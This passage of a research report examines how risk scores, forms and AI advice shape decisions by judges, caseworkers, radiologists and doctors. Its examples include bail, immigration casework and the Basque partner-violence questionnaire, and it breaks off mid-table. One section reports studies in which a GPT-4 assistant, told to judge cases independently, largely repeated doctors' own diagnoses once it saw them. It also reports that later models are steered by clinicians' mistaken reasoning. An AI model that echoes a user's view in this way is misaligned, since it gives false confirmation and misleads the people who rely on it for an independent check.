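Judges may follow a score because they worry about how a mistake will look. The public can see the mistake when a judge releases somebody who then commits a crime, but nobody finds out when a judge detains somebody who would have behaved well. A recommendation to release lets the judge share the blame if the person commits a crime, while a recommendation to detain can increase the blame for releasing them. Albright mentions a Milwaukee case in which a man released on low bail committed a killing and the district attorney faced calls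 for removal, partly because the bail did not match the risk assessment.

Some judges may instead have followed the recommendation because they thought they should respect the legislature, and others because they would have had to give a reason for departing from it. Either motive would produce the same figures without being an error of judgement.

### When an error against advice costs more

McLaughlin and Spiess (2022), in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, model mathematically how such pressures change decisions. In their model, society is harmed when a judge detains someone who would have behaved well or releases someone who offends. The judge cares about both harms, but also faces a personal penalty for an error only if it went against the recommendation.

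Suppose a needless detention does 1 unit of harm to society and a bad release does 4. By the same reasoning used to set the cut-off for investigating a family, the judge should release anyone whose risk is at most 1 / (1 + 4), or 20 percent. Suppose also that there is an added penalty of 5 for a bad release when the advice was to detain, and of 1 for a needless detention when the advice was to release.

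| Advice | Needless detention costs the judge | Bad release costs the judge | Judge releases up to a risk of |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 4 | 20% |
| "Detain" | 1 | 4 + 5 = 9 | 10% |
| "Release" | 1 + 1 = 2 | 4 | 33% |

Suppose a judge puts a defendant's risk at 15 percent after considering everything, including the tool's advice. The expected loss to society is 0.15 × 4, or 0.60, from release and 0.85 × 1, or 0.85, from detention, so the judge should release. But if the tool recommended detention, the judge's own expected loss from release is 0.15 × 9, or 1.35. The judge then does better by detaining, which is the worse decision for society, despite having understood the case perfectly.

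The same calculation can apply to Kentucky. If the legislature's recommendation halves the blame for a bad release, the judge's loss from one falls from 4 to 2, and the cut-off rises from 20 to 33 percent.

McLaughlin and Spiess prove that people follow recommendations more often as the penalties for wrongly departing from them grow. If the penalties are large enough, people depart from a recommendation only when they are certain, so whatever they know but can't be sure of goes unused. The penalties matter most in doubtful cases, because someone who is sure of the answer expects no error and therefore no penalty. In some situations, giving any recommendation leads to worse decisions than giving none, which could not happen without the penalties if people interpreted the recommendation correctly.

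The penalty for wrongly overriding a score can come from outside, as an audit or a public scandal, or from the decision-maker's own regret. Psychologists have found that people mind a loss more than they enjoy an equal gain, and that they measure both from a reference point. If the recommendation becomes the reference point, a mistake made against it will feel worse even if nobody else ever learns of it. The same equations describe both kinds of penalty, so researchers cannot tell from a good fit to the data which one is influencing decisions. An office could learn more by guaranteeing that nobody will trace errors to individuals. Staff who had feared blame should then override the score more often, but the guarantee should make no difference to those who only dreaded the regret.

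Elections change the outside pressure on judges but have little effect on their skills or information. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that just before the vote, judges facing competitive partisan elections became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants. Their release decisions returned to normal soon afterwards. Released defendants missed court or were arrested again at about the same rate throughout, so following the tool more often seems to have done little for public safety.

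An error of judgement would not vary with the electoral calendar. However, judges may have wanted to look tough before the election regardless of what the tool recommended. High-risk defendants are the obvious ones to detain for that purpose, and detaining them would raise agreement with the tool even if its recommendation had no influence.

### The extra work of rejecting a recommendation

Rejecting a score can also take more work than accepting it. The UK Home Office's Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases program seems to have been set up this way. The campaign group Privacy International says in *Automating the hostile environment* that officials must explain only rejections, citing internal documents it obtained after a year of freedom of information requests. Staff training materials mention recommendations on deportations, bail conditions and cases under the EU Settlement Scheme,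 which gives residence rights to EU citizens.

The claim that officials must give reasons for rejecting a recommendation, but not for accepting one, rests on one critic's reading of the Home Office's documents. Lawyers for affected migrants gave it some support when they told Privacy International that officials sometimes accept recommendations without recording any reasons. Their account is consistent with the claim but doesn't show that officials have to give reasons when they reject a recommendation.

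During an ICO investigation of an information request, the Home Office said that staff are free to reject recommendations, so it was not answering the objection about extra work. It also told the regulator that the program saves staff the time they would spend searching for the next case or action to consider, which leaves more time for casework. If officials spend that time reading files, the program could improve their decisions.

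Having to write an explanation for each rejection can deter even officials who are certain that a score is wrong, because the explanation takes time even when the rejection is obviously right. Blame does not deter these officials in McLaughlin and Spiess's model, where officials incur a penalty only if their departure turns out to be wrong. Suppose a caseworker has 40 recommendations to deal with in a seven-hour day. If checking a file takes eight minutes and explaining a rejection takes another fifteen, the caseworker can check all 40 files and reject six of the recommendations. A seventh rejection would mean working late or leaving a file unchecked.

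Officials reportedly have longer to change a rejection than an acceptance. This gives managers more time to overturn rejections, which could increase acceptances. But a caseworker who is unsure might prefer to reject, because that decision can be changed for longer.

Requiring people to explain an override can be reasonable. Many of the bail judges' overrides in the previous section made decisions worse, and a judge who detained somebody over a missing telephone number might have reconsidered if he or she had had to write that reason down. The objection to the Home Office's reported rule is that officials must give reasons only when they override. If they had to give a short reason for every decision, accepting would no longer be the quicker choice.

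### When people reject scores instead

Algorithm aversion, or undue distrust of an accurate algorithm, can instead lead people to reject a score. McLaughlin and Spiess cite research that supports both tendencies. Dietvorst and colleagues found in 2015 that people who had watched an algorithm make mistakes became less willing to use it, even when it had done better than a person. Logg and colleagues found in 2019 that people often gave advice more weight when they thought it came from an algorithm. The two findings are compatible, since people may trust an algorithm at first and lose that trust after seeing it fail.

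People are therefore more likely to reject a score if they have seen the machine make mistakes, but officials have little chance to recognise a mistake in a two-year forecast about a family. People are also more likely to reject a score if they already have an opinion. The Douglas County caseworkers discussed each report before they opened the score, and then mostly explained away the scores they disagreed with. The students in the flight simulator, by contrast, had formed no view of a gauge when they received the aid's instruction about it.

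People also disregard scores that don't help them with their own decision, as most of the Pennsylvania judges did. And they may reject a score because they think following it would be wrong. For *Overriding (In)justice*, Riley (2024) interviewed 74 people who work in American pretrial services and the courts around them. In Virginia, pretrial officers interview defendants in jail, calculate a risk score and pass a recommendation to the judge. The officers can override the recommendation, but must justify this to the court in writing.

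Many officers told Riley that they influenced the result in less visible ways. One item asks whether the defendant is employed, which officers are trained to define as working at least 20 hours a week or being someone's main carer. One officer did not care whether defendants paid tax on their earnings, because he thought the item was meant to capture whether work gave structure to their time. Another officer could read the same item more strictly and give the same defendant a higher score. Riley counts such choices as overrides if officers make them to change the result, even though the records may not show them. If a formal override takes more work than reading one item generously, requiring written reasons for overrides may make officers' disagreement with the score harder to see without reducing it.

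Fear of blame can lead officials to follow a score or override it, depending on which mistake people will notice. It gives them a reason to accept recommendations to detain and reject recommendations to release, as US immigration officers did. The bail judges in the mid-Atlantic city did the opposite, so fear of blame can't have been the main influence on their decisions unless they were more afraid of criticism for filling the jail than for releasing people.

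A person can also rely on the same tool too much in some cases and too little in others. The Nottingham readers often dismissed areas that the AI had wrongly marked, but missed cancers when it marked nothing. Telling staff not to trust a program may lead them to reject more of its warnings, including correct ones, without changing how they handle cases in which it gives no warning.

### Programs that argue for their scores

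Language models can attach a written argument to a score. *Augmentation or erosion* raises the concern that fluent, confident text will make automation bias more likely, because it can sound more certain than the result justifies. None of the studies the review identified had tested this directly. The two mammography experiments from 2026 don't test it either, since their programs marked or graded images.

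A written argument might make some errors easier to catch. A caseworker who reads that the father was in jail last year can check the record and find that it belongs to another man, but can't check a score of 18 this way. However, an argument built from true facts is harder to resist, even if it leaves out the most important fact. Current models are also much more accurate than the tools of the 2010s, so staff will see fewer errors and get less practice spotting them.

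A written argument for the score could also add to the fear of blame. If a supervisor overrides a score that came with written reasons, those reasons stay in the file, and an inquiry will read them if the child comes to harm. With only a number, the supervisor could later say that it didn't account for the new report. To separate these effects, researchers could show staff the same wrong scores with and without a written argument, and tell half of each group that a manager would review their decisions.

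## How can judging by a form draw attention away from context?

In 2018 a woman in Spain's Basque Country reported her former husband to the police. An officer asked her a set of standard questions, such as whether he was very jealous or controlling and whether her life was in danger. He had not threatened to kill her, and she did not think he would. A program used her answers to calculate a score, which put the risk of severe violence as low. The judge who received the police report thought the risk was high because the man was stalking the woman and her daughter, walking around their house and buzzing their entryphone, which was damaging their mental health. The questionnaire had nowhere to record this behaviour.

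*Judging the algorithm* (Valdivia, Hyde-Vaamonde and García Marcos, 2024) calls the woman María. The program's rating is an example of form-based judgement, which means judging a case by fields, items or criteria fixed in advance, on paper or in software. People who follow a wrong score out of haste or fear of blame usually have the evidence against it available. But a form can do harm earlier, by influencing which facts anyone collects.

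### From María's account to a number

The process starts when somebody decides which questions go on the form. Clinical psychologists designed the Basque questionnaire with the police, who had too few officers able to assess partner violence. The designers began with a 58-item interview, which officers used with 1,081 men reported between October 2005 and August 2006. The police classed 269 as severely violent and 812 as less severely violent. The designers then kept the 20 items that best separated the two groups.

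A behaviour can be missing from such a form because nobody thought of it, or because it did not separate the groups well enough. Rare behaviour easily fails that test even if it is alarming when it occurs, just as Meehl's formula for cinema visits had no place for broken legs. If the officer writes down a fact that has no field on the form, a later reader can still find it. María's judge could find such facts because the police sent a written report along with the score.

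Some facts also fit the form's items only roughly. An officer might have counted the stalking under the item on jealousy and controlling behaviour. The court would then have learned that the man was controlling, but not that he was standing outside her home.

Next, staff look for information that the form has a field for. An officer with 20 questions to get through will tend to ask follow-up questions that help answer those 20. If nobody asks María what else her former husband does, and she does not think to mention the entryphone, it never enters the file. A later reader can't recover the missing information or even notice that it is missing, because a report that omits stalking looks the same whether there was none or nobody asked. A language model that reads the whole report has the same problem, so somebody would have to go back and talk to María.

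The program then combines the answers into one number. On a form with 20 yes-or-no questions worth one point each, there would be 184,756 ways to score 10, and two men could both score 10 without a single "yes" in common. The Basque items do not all carry the same weight, but their total also doesn't show which answers produced it.

The total also hides how uncertain the answers were. Officers had to decide whether a man's jealousy was "very intense", and two officers could easily disagree. They reported such jealousy for 76.6 percent of the severely violent men and 55.9 percent of the others, so even a correct "yes" is weak evidence. A revised version of the tool replaces missing answers with an averaged score, and the judge cannot tell how many answers the officer had. The judge could easily recover all this if the completed form reached the court with the total. A Basque judge told Valdivia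 and colleagues of repeated failed attempts to find out what a score was based on.

Finally, people treat the number as a description of the case. The same judge pointed out that a defence lawyer can oppose restrictions by saying that the police rate the risk as low. Some judges have only an hour to decide on protective measures. They may also misunderstand "low", because the designers compared men whose partners had already reported them for violence. A low risk within that group may be a high risk compared with men in general. The rest of the file is still available, but it helps only if the judge has the time and a reason to read it.

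María's story is good evidence that a form can omit something a judge considers important. It is much weaker evidence that the judge's rating was more accurate, because Valdivia and colleagues do not report what her former husband did later. The judge's rating may not contradict the questionnaire's result, since the questionnaire was meant to identify severe violence, while the judge was also concerned about the harm the stalking had already done. The paper's account of the courts relies on a single judge's experience, and one of its authors is a judge in the region.

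### How often the Basque questionnaire is wrong

The designers recommended a cut-off of 10 points. Some of the figures below are this report's own calculations, based on the error rates that Valdivia and colleagues give for that cut-off.

| | Police classed the man as severely violent | Police classed him as less severely violent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire rated him severe | 129 | 151 | 280 |
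| Questionnaire rated him not severe | 140 | 661 | 801 |
| Total | 269 | 812 | 1,081 |

The questionnaire missed 52 percent of the severely violent men. It was right about 73.1 percent of all the men, but someone who called every man "not severe" would have been right about 75.1 percent.

A cut-off of 8 would have identified 65 percent of the severely violent men but wrongly flagged 35 percent of the others. A cut-off of 12 would have identified only 29 percent and wrongly flagged 6 percent. The designers thought 10 struck a reasonable balance. Valdivia and colleagues object that missing a dangerous man is worse than wrongly flagging a less dangerous one. If it is four times as bad, the errors in the table add up to 4 × 140 + 151, or 711 units of harm, and a cut-off of 8 would reduce this to about 660. The improvement is small because the items separate the two groups poorly, whatever the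 cut-off.

The table also shows that a judge should conclude little from a "not severe" rating. About 25 percent of all the men were severely violent, and so were 17.5 percent of those the questionnaire rated as not severe. In the terms used earlier, the rating has a likelihood ratio of about 0.64. A fact only 1.6 times as common among severely violent men as among the others would cancel out the rating, if the questionnaire had not already counted that fact.

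These figures probably make the questionnaire look more accurate than it is, because the designers chose its items using the same men's cases. They also measure agreement with the police about violence that had already happened. The share of future attackers whom the tool misses could be higher or lower than 52 percent, and very little research has compared its ratings with later violence.

### Looking for one thing and missing another

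The best experimental evidence that people look for what has a field on the form, and so miss other things, comes from medical imaging. In 2004 Eugenio Alberdi and colleagues had 20 readers examine 60 sets of mammograms, half of which contained cancer, with software that marked suspicious areas. They deliberately included many cancers that the software had failed to mark correctly. These readers found fewer of the cancers than 19 others who examined the same images without the software, and the difference was greatest for cancers the software had not marked correctly. The Nottingham experiment from 2026 found much the same with a newer tool, so the problem doesn't seem to be limited to old software.

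Readers may miss something in an unmarked area because the lack of a mark reassures them, not because marks elsewhere draw their attention away. In a 2013 experiment without that reassurance, Trafton Drew, Melissa Võ and Jeremy Wolfe asked 24 radiologists to search chest scans for lung nodules, small lumps that can be a sign of cancer. They had inserted a picture of a gorilla, about 48 times the size of an average nodule, into the last scan. Twenty radiologists did not report seeing it, although eye tracking showed that most of those 20 had looked straight at it.

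The gorilla experiment suggests that people can overlook a fact in front of them if they are looking for something else. But these radiologists had no form or software and had only been told to find nodules. A caseworker who visits a home to look for signs of neglect might overlook other dangers in the same way, with or without a questionnaire.

It is unclear how far these results apply to case files. A sentence such as "he buzzes the entryphone at night" is easier to understand than a grey patch on a scan, so an unexpected fact may stand out more in a report than in an image. Stalking is also highly relevant to a judge's task, whereas the gorilla was irrelevant to the radiologists'. Both differences suggest that people would miss less in a file. But unlike the gorilla, which was on the scan whether or not anyone looked for it, a fact may be missing from a case file because nobody thought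 to ask about it or write it down.

A closer test would be to give caseworkers the same file, with an unusual and worrying fact in the notes, and ask what concerned them most. Half of them would fill in a standard form before answering. If that half mentioned the fact less often than the others, the form would be the likely cause.

### What social workers do with their forms

Most research on forms in child protection is ethnographic, with researchers spending long periods watching and interviewing people at work. This research can show how staff use a form, but seldom whether their decisions would be better without one.

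The term "descriptive tyranny" comes from White, Hall and Peckover (2009), in *The Descriptive Tyranny of the Common Assessment Framework*. The framework was a standard form meant for everyone in England who worked with children, from teachers to health visitors, to use when assessing a child or referring one to another service. Its supporters hoped it would give these professions a common language and reduce the number of children referred to local authorities. White and colleagues examined how the form required staff to describe and interpret a child's situation.

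They found that practitioners made strategic and moral choices about whether to complete a form, when to do it and how to word it, rather than simply submitting to those demands. Their choices depended on what they might have to answer for and how much they knew about child welfare. Like the Virginia pretrial officers who interpreted a question about employment generously, they kept some of their discretion, but a later reader would see only the finished form.

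*Risk, Instrumentalism and the Humane Project in Social Work* (Broadhurst, Hall and colleagues, 2010) describes in more detail what such forms leave out. The researchers studied five local authorities in England and Wales between 2007 and 2009, through 280 days of observation, 12 focus groups and 60 interviews. They chose the paper's three examples, which come from two of these authorities, for being typical and rich in detail.

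In one example, a student social worker had to complete a standard assessment of a girl with severe disabilities. Her school had said she sometimes smelled and often had head lice, which could look like neglect on a form designed around child protection. The student had learned from the family that it was extremely hard to get her to sit still in a bath, and he recorded this as the explanation. The family had asked for help and resented a form that led him to judge the state of their kitchen. After they objected to his draft, he reworded some passages and removed others, partly because he feared they would otherwise refuse a service the girl needed.

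The student may well have understood this family better than the form allowed. But the same events could also mean that the parents had persuaded the student to play down neglect. Broadhurst and colleagues say that such informal reasoning is open to error, and that they are describing it rather than evaluating it. They do not compare the student's conclusion with anyone else's.

The software could also add things that nobody had said. The student said that when he printed the assessment for the parents, some questions appeared as statements in bold type, even if he had not confirmed them. One example was that the child regularly wet and soiled the bed. A later reader might notice a missing fact, but would have little reason to doubt a plain statement in an official report.

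A second example shows how a risk level from one office may not answer another office's question. A pregnant woman had married a man soon after he served 12 years in prison for murdering the mother of his children. The probation service considered him a low risk to the population as a whole, but the child protection team wanted to know whether he was a danger to one baby. Team members worked with the couple for months and watched their behaviour change from hostility to gratitude. The baby stayed with the mother and was doing well some months afterwards. That outcome is reassuring, but it doesn't show that the team judged the risk correctly, since most children would probably come to no harm within a few months even in a dangerous home.

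Forms also take up time. Some of the social workers said they had become record keepers and coordinators, with little opportunity to use their skills. The government had put the assessments into a computer system with fixed deadlines. Another ethnography of that system, *The Chiasmus of Design*, concludes that measures meant to make children safer had the opposite effect. In 2011 a government-commissioned review by the social work researcher Eileen Munro called for a less bureaucratic system with less focus on compliance. Community Care's *Eileen Munro on the legacy of her child protection review* reports that children in England now have a single assessment instead of separate initial and core ones.

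Using a form for years might also affect what people learn. Gillingham studied how child protection workers in Queensland, Australia, used four tools that a research centre in Wisconsin had developed for deciding how to handle new reports and investigations. They did not use the tools as the designers intended, and the tools tended to undermine the growth of expertise. Another paper from this research, *Decision-making tools and the development of expertise in child protection practitioners* (2011), has a subtitle about whether the department was "just breeding workers who are good at ticking boxes".

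These two findings are hard to reconcile. If workers made up their own minds and filled in the tools afterwards, they were still practising judgement, so the tools could hardly have replaced it. Perhaps the paperwork left less time for families and for discussing cases with experienced colleagues, or managers valued a completed form more than a good explanation. The 2011 paper suggests the second explanation, as it stresses how an organisation regards its tools in relation to the expertise of its staff. Without a comparable office that had no tools, nobody can tell how quickly the Queensland workers would otherwise have learned.

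### Does a score change the question?

Some philosophers argue that risk tools, besides leaving out facts, change what people think a decision is about. Pruss (2021), in *Mechanical Jurisprudence and Domain Distortion*, calls this "domain distortion" and makes two arguments about criminal sentencing.

Legal formalism is the view that laws have a fixed meaning from which a judge can work out the single correct result in each case. In the early twentieth century, legal realists replied that judges also rely, and should rely, on things outside the text of the law, such as the public good. Pruss argues that courts assume formalism when they use a risk tool to limit judges' discretion and make sentences consistent. The tool gives the same result for the same inputs, even if the world or the defendant's circumstances have changed, and it can't reinterpret a legal rule.

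This argument works well against a score that determines the sentence, but less well against one that a judge treats as evidence. A judge can believe a forecast that somebody has a 60 percent chance of being arrested again and still ask what the law requires, because the forecast is not an interpretation of the law. Pruss accepts that the practical effect depends on how much scores influence judges, and the evidence on this is mixed. Kentucky's recommendations changed many bail decisions, but most of the Pennsylvania judges Pruss later interviewed never looked at their tool's output.

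The other argument concerns the purpose of punishment. COMPAS, the tool in the Wisconsin case, uses information about a defendant's education and family. Such facts may help predict another arrest, but they have little to do with how much blame the defendant deserves for the crime. A court that lets them affect the sentence therefore assumes that punishment is meant to prevent crime rather than give offenders what they deserve. The 1984 US federal sentencing guidelines avoided this by excluding characteristics such as age and race, even where these predicted reoffending.

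This argument is stronger, and like the earlier objection to counting the separation of a defendant's parents, it applies even to a score that is only an indication. It also suggests that the usual complaint about forms is incomplete. COMPAS covers much of a defendant's background, so part of the trouble is that it includes context the court may have no right to use. Pruss acknowledges, however, that judges were considering the risk of reoffending long before they had such tools. The tools may only have made an existing aim more prominent.

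An older criticism holds that calculation is replacing judgement altogether. In 1971 the political philosopher Hannah Arendt wrote that the American officials who planned the Vietnam War "did not judge; they calculated". Five years later the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum extended the criticism to computers.

One reply is that calculation cannot replace judgement, because it depends on judgement throughout. A baking machine can't follow a recipe that calls for a dash of salt until somebody decides how many grams that is. For the Basque questionnaire, police officers decided which of the 1,081 men were severely violent, psychologists decided what to ask, and an officer decides whether a man's jealousy is very intense. The total depends on all of these judgements, but the court can't see them or question the people who made them. On this view, an office should worry less about losing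 human judgement than about relying on old judgements without knowing what they were.

Another part of the reply is that a program can't question the concepts it works with, whereas a person can rethink what "controlling" means on hearing about the entryphone. That is true of a questionnaire but much less clearly true of a current language model. If María's report mentions the entryphone, someone can ask the model whether this counts as controlling behaviour and get a reasoned answer.

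"Live theory", a related set of ideas from online forums about AI safety, covers formal methods in general. *The effectiveness of systematic thinking*, an introduction to the ideas of the researcher Sahil, argues that formal methods spread so widely because their results do not depend on context. An engineer can use an equation without knowing who derived it or why. This independence from context also makes formal methods a poor fit for matters such as health and fairness, where the right answer varies with the circumstances. Sahil hopes that cheap AI will let people adapt general ideas to each situation instead of applying one fixed rule everywhere.

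The Basque score is easy to pass on because it leaves out nearly everything about María, and a judge who has never met her can read it in a second. Sahil's proposed alternative, that systems should have more "sensitivity", is much vaguer. A commenter, Steve Petersen, asked what exactly that means. Sahil told another reader that to be sensitive to something is to respond to its meaning with care. That definition would not help a police force find out whether a new system detects stalking more reliably than the questionnaire does. To test this, the force would need a list of things the system should detect, which is itself a kind of form.

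### The case for forms

A form can also direct attention to something people would have missed. A social worker in the study by Broadhurst and colleagues explained that she had to see children moving when she visited them because, in an earlier abuse case, a social worker had seen the child but not the child's injured legs, which were under a blanket. This rule can seem pedantic to a visitor who knows the family well, but it protects children from a mistake that a sensible person has already made.

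The best-known measured benefit comes from surgery. In 2009 Alex Haynes and colleagues reported that deaths fell from 1.5 to 0.8 percent of patients, and complications from 11 to 7 percent, after eight hospitals around the world introduced a 19-item safety checklist. The study compared patients before and after the change, so other improvements may have contributed. In 2014 David Urbach and colleagues found no significant fall in deaths after 101 hospitals in Ontario adopted such checklists. This may mean that a checklist achieves little when staff only tick the boxes, which would fit what Gillingham saw in Queensland.

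Surgical checklists avoid some of the dangers of the Basque questionnaire. They remind staff to do particular things, such as confirming the patient's identity, and nobody adds up the ticks to decide how much danger the patient is in. Their success is therefore good evidence for using prompts, but we can learn little from it about scores.

Standard questions can also make judgements of people more accurate. In a 2022 review of research on hiring, Paul Sackett and colleagues estimated that ratings from structured interviews, in which every candidate answers the same questions, have a correlation of 0.42 with later job performance, compared with 0.19 for unstructured interviews. Interviewers evidently gain less than one might expect from being free to follow up interesting remarks.

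Judging without a form can also lead to mistakes. Pruss describes an experiment in which US federal judges decided fictitious cases. Whether the defendant seemed likeable predicted their decisions better than the legal precedents did, although the judges' written reasons mentioned only the law. The judges were paying attention to context that should not have mattered. Time pressure makes such mistakes more likely, and an analysis for the UK's Department for Education found that heavy workloads make social workers rely more on intuition.

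Barlow, Fisher and Jones's *Systematic review of models of analysing significant harm*, funded by the same department, reports that social workers are good at gathering information about families but find it hard to analyse. It cites research in which child protection assessments were only slightly better than guesses. If that is typical, an office that abandons its forms to protect professional judgement may be relying on judgement that does not work very well.

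The review covers three systems of tools, eleven individual tools and two audit tools, and finds good evidence for very few of them. The main exception is a short risk assessment from California, which had evidence of accuracy, consistency and benefit, though other places that adopted it ran into serious problems. Two British tools, one with 120 items, cover far more of a family's circumstances but had little evidence to support them. A longer form leaves out less, but takes more time to complete and gives staff more boxes to think about while they talk to a parent.

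Barlow and colleagues favour "structured professional judgement", in which a professional makes the decision with the support of a standard tool. Nesta, a British innovation foundation, agrees and considers the supposed conflict between evidence and professional judgement outdated. The approach is sensible in principle, but it resembles what the Basque courts already have, where a judge receives a score and a written report and then decides. Barlow and colleagues warn that tools have done harm where offices introduced them without proper training, supervision and support from managers.

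A form leaves out the same things every time, so once someone notices a gap, the designers can close it for everyone. Critics of forms tend to overlook this advantage. Without a form, one officer might forget to ask about stalking because it is late and another because the woman seems calm, and no single change would fix both. María's judge noticed a gap in the Basque questionnaire, and adding a question about stalking could have helped the next woman who reported it.

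## Which ways of presenting a score keep human judgement independent?

An office that uses a score can choose when staff see it, how it is displayed and whether a recommendation comes with it. Officials should form their own view but also change their minds when the score is right, and these two aims conflict. A design can protect officials' independence so well that the score hardly affects their decisions, as nearly happened in Douglas County, where caseworkers discussed each report before opening the score. It can also make the score so influential that officials follow it by default.

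### Judging first and seeing the score afterwards

The most direct way to protect people's judgement is to hide the score until they have recorded a decision, which they can then revise. In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) tested this with 19 veterinary radiologists, who examined the same 40 X-rays of dogs for 33 possible findings. An AI gave a percentage for each finding and marked those of at least 60 with a red triangle. Eleven radiologists saw this output from the start, and eight saw it only after entering their own diagnoses.

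When the AI flagged a finding, the radiologists who saw the flag from the start reported that finding 71 percent of the time, against 65 percent for those who judged first. Judging first made people more independent of the AI, but it did so whether the AI was right or wrong. The effect on accuracy is clearest for the findings on which radiologists seldom disagree:

| | Accuracy when the AI was right | Accuracy when the AI was wrong |
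|---|---|---|
| Saw the AI's output from the start | 96% | 62% |
| Judged first | 94% | 66% |

Judging first lowered accuracy by 2 points when the AI was right and raised it by 4 points when the AI was wrong. At those rates, it improves overall accuracy only if the AI is wrong more than a third of the time, but this AI was wrong on about 6 percent of all findings. This threshold is only a rough guide because the differences are small and few radiologists took part. Still, the results show how a design can reduce automation bias without improving decisions.

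The radiologists who judged first also made little use of the AI afterwards. They changed only 70 of 10,560 diagnoses, or about 5 percent of those on which they had disagreed with the AI. Reopening a finished decision takes effort, and people tend to feel more regret about a bad outcome if they reversed their first choice. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* adds that overconfidence may distort the first judgement and then make the person give it too much weight.

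Judging first took no more time on average. It also made almost no difference to findings that needed urgent care, perhaps because the radiologists examined those carefully anyway.

Hiding the score at first is one of several "cognitive forcing functions", features that make people think before they accept a suggestion. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) compared three of them in an online experiment with 199 people. Participants looked at a picture of a meal and replaced the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one that tasted similar. A simulated AI suggested replacements and was right about three quarters of the time. Some people saw its suggestion immediately, while others first had to make their own choice, wait 30 seconds or click a button.

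When the AI was wrong, people who immediately saw its suggestion identified the right ingredient 8 percent of the time, compared with 27 percent for people with any of the three forcing functions and 49 percent for people without AI. Across all questions, though, people with a forcing function were right 57 percent of the time, and those who saw the suggestion immediately were right 56 percent of the time. These figures imply that forcing lowered success from roughly 72 to 67 percent when the AI was right, which cancelled out most of the gain.

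Participants also found the forcing designs more complex. When the AI was wrong, the designs clearly helped only people who said they enjoyed demanding thinking to correctly choose both the ingredient to remove and its replacement. In an office, such a design may therefore help the staff who need it least.

People's first judgements can also become less independent as they see more scores. Portela, Castillo and colleagues (2024), in *A comparative user study of human predictions in algorithm-supported recidivism risk assessment*, asked people to predict whether released prisoners would reoffend. After each prediction, participants saw the output of a machine-learning version of RisCanvi, the risk assessment tool used in Catalan prisons, and could revise their answer. Over eleven cases, even their first predictions moved closer to the program's. They may have learned something useful from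 it, such as which facts matter, or begun to guess its output.

People may also put less effort into a first answer if they expect help with the second. In one round, first predictions were less accurate among participants who expected to see the program's output than in a control group that never saw it. Portela and colleagues suggest that the participants expecting help may have tried less hard, but the control group had only 17 people.

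### When the program sees the person's answer

A language model can lose its independence too. *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial in which 70 American doctors worked through written cases with a customised version of GPT-4. Doctors who saw the AI's opinion first scored 85 percent on a marking scheme for diagnostic reasoning. Those who judged first scored 75 percent before consulting the AI and 82 percent afterwards. The difference between 85 and 82 percent could easily be due to chance, and neither group did better than the AI alone.

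In the second group, the AI received the doctor's answers along with the case. It was instructed to analyse the case independently first, but it seems not to have done so. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI listed all three of the doctor's possible diagnoses 48 percent of the time when it had received them, and 3 percent of the time when it had not. A doctor who took this agreement as confirmation would be counting their own opinion twice.

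Later models are less easily misled by a doctor's mistaken reasoning, though the effect varies between them. In *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026) tested 21 configurations of eight models on 61 published medical cases. When they added a doctor's reasoning that missed the correct diagnosis, the share of answers that included the correct diagnosis fell by 5.4 percentage points on average. It fell by almost 30 points for GPT-4o and hardly at all for Gemini 3 Pro. Good reasoning from a doctor raised the share by 20.4 points on average, although part of that gain may have come from models just repeating the doctor's answer.

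An office can keep the official's assessment from influencing the model's by having the model finish first. The office can still withhold the model's answer until the official has judged the case. However, the model can't use facts that only the official knows, unless the official adds them to the file without a conclusion such as "I think this family is safe".

Having people make their own judgement before they see the score is a poor choice if delay is dangerous. In *Design Patterns of Human-AI Interfaces in Healthcare* (2025), three of the experts consulted thought that clinicians should immediately see a warning of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection.

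People who see the machine's opinion first do not always defer to it. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, four radiologists reviewed mammograms after either an AI or another radiologist gave a first opinion. Their odds of overturning a wrong opinion were about twice as high when it came from the AI. They may have trusted the AI less than a colleague, or its mistakes may have been easier to spot.

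### Probabilities, ranges and sets of answers

A verdict such as "high risk" doesn't show how close the case was to the cut-off. The dog X-ray study suggests that a verdict can influence people even if they also see the number behind it. The AI marked findings it scored at 60 to 65 percent with red triangles, but not those it scored at 55 to 59 percent. Radiologists who saw the AI's output from the start reported 48 percent of the first group and only 20 percent of the second. Among radiologists who made their own judgement before seeing the output, the shares were 40 and 25 percent.

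An office that wants its score to serve as evidence could therefore show the percentage without the triangle. That would remove the sudden jump at the cut-off, but Fogliato and colleagues did not test whether it would improve diagnoses.

The RisCanvi tests, with 609 participants in all, compared several displays. Some participants saw only a risk category, such as "low". Others also saw a percentage, or a score from 0 to 10 that compared the prisoner with other prisoners. Portela and colleagues measured how often people's predictions would rank a randomly chosen reoffender above a randomly chosen non-reoffender. Guessing would do so 50 percent of the time.

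Adding the percentage to the category made little difference. Participants achieved 61 percent with it and 62 percent without it. In the next round, which used slightly different cases, participants achieved 67 percent with the percentage and 62 percent with the relative score, a difference that could be chance. The program alone achieved 75 percent on those cases. The control group, who never saw the program's output, achieved 65 percent, so neither display helped much.

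People can interpret even a well-calibrated percentage differently. In group discussions afterwards, prison professionals said they considered a risk above 30 percent high, while some data scientists did not think even 50 percent was high. Some of the professionals also said that when they used the real RisCanvi, they sometimes offset a high rating on one item with a low rating on another to make the result match their own view of the prisoner. A better display will do little to inform staff who have already decided what the result should be.

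A range, such as "between 10 and 35 percent", also shows how uncertain the estimate is. If the cut-off is 20 percent, the official can see that the estimate does not settle the case. A prediction set is a related design that lists every answer the program cannot rule out. Designers can set it up so that the list contains the right answer in, say, 90 percent of cases. The list is longer in difficult cases, and in a yes-or-no decision it may contain both answers, which in effect leaves the decision to the official.

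Offering several answers may seem more respectful of human judgement than offering one, but it did not help in a recent experiment with doctors. Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, gave 228 critical care physicians up to six difficult cases, each with 14 to 16 possible treatments. A panel of five experts had rated every treatment in advance. At random, the physicians received one of three kinds of advice from the same AI, and they treated one case without any:

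| What the physicians saw | Chose a treatment with the top rating | Would have done so by always following the advice |
|---|---|---|
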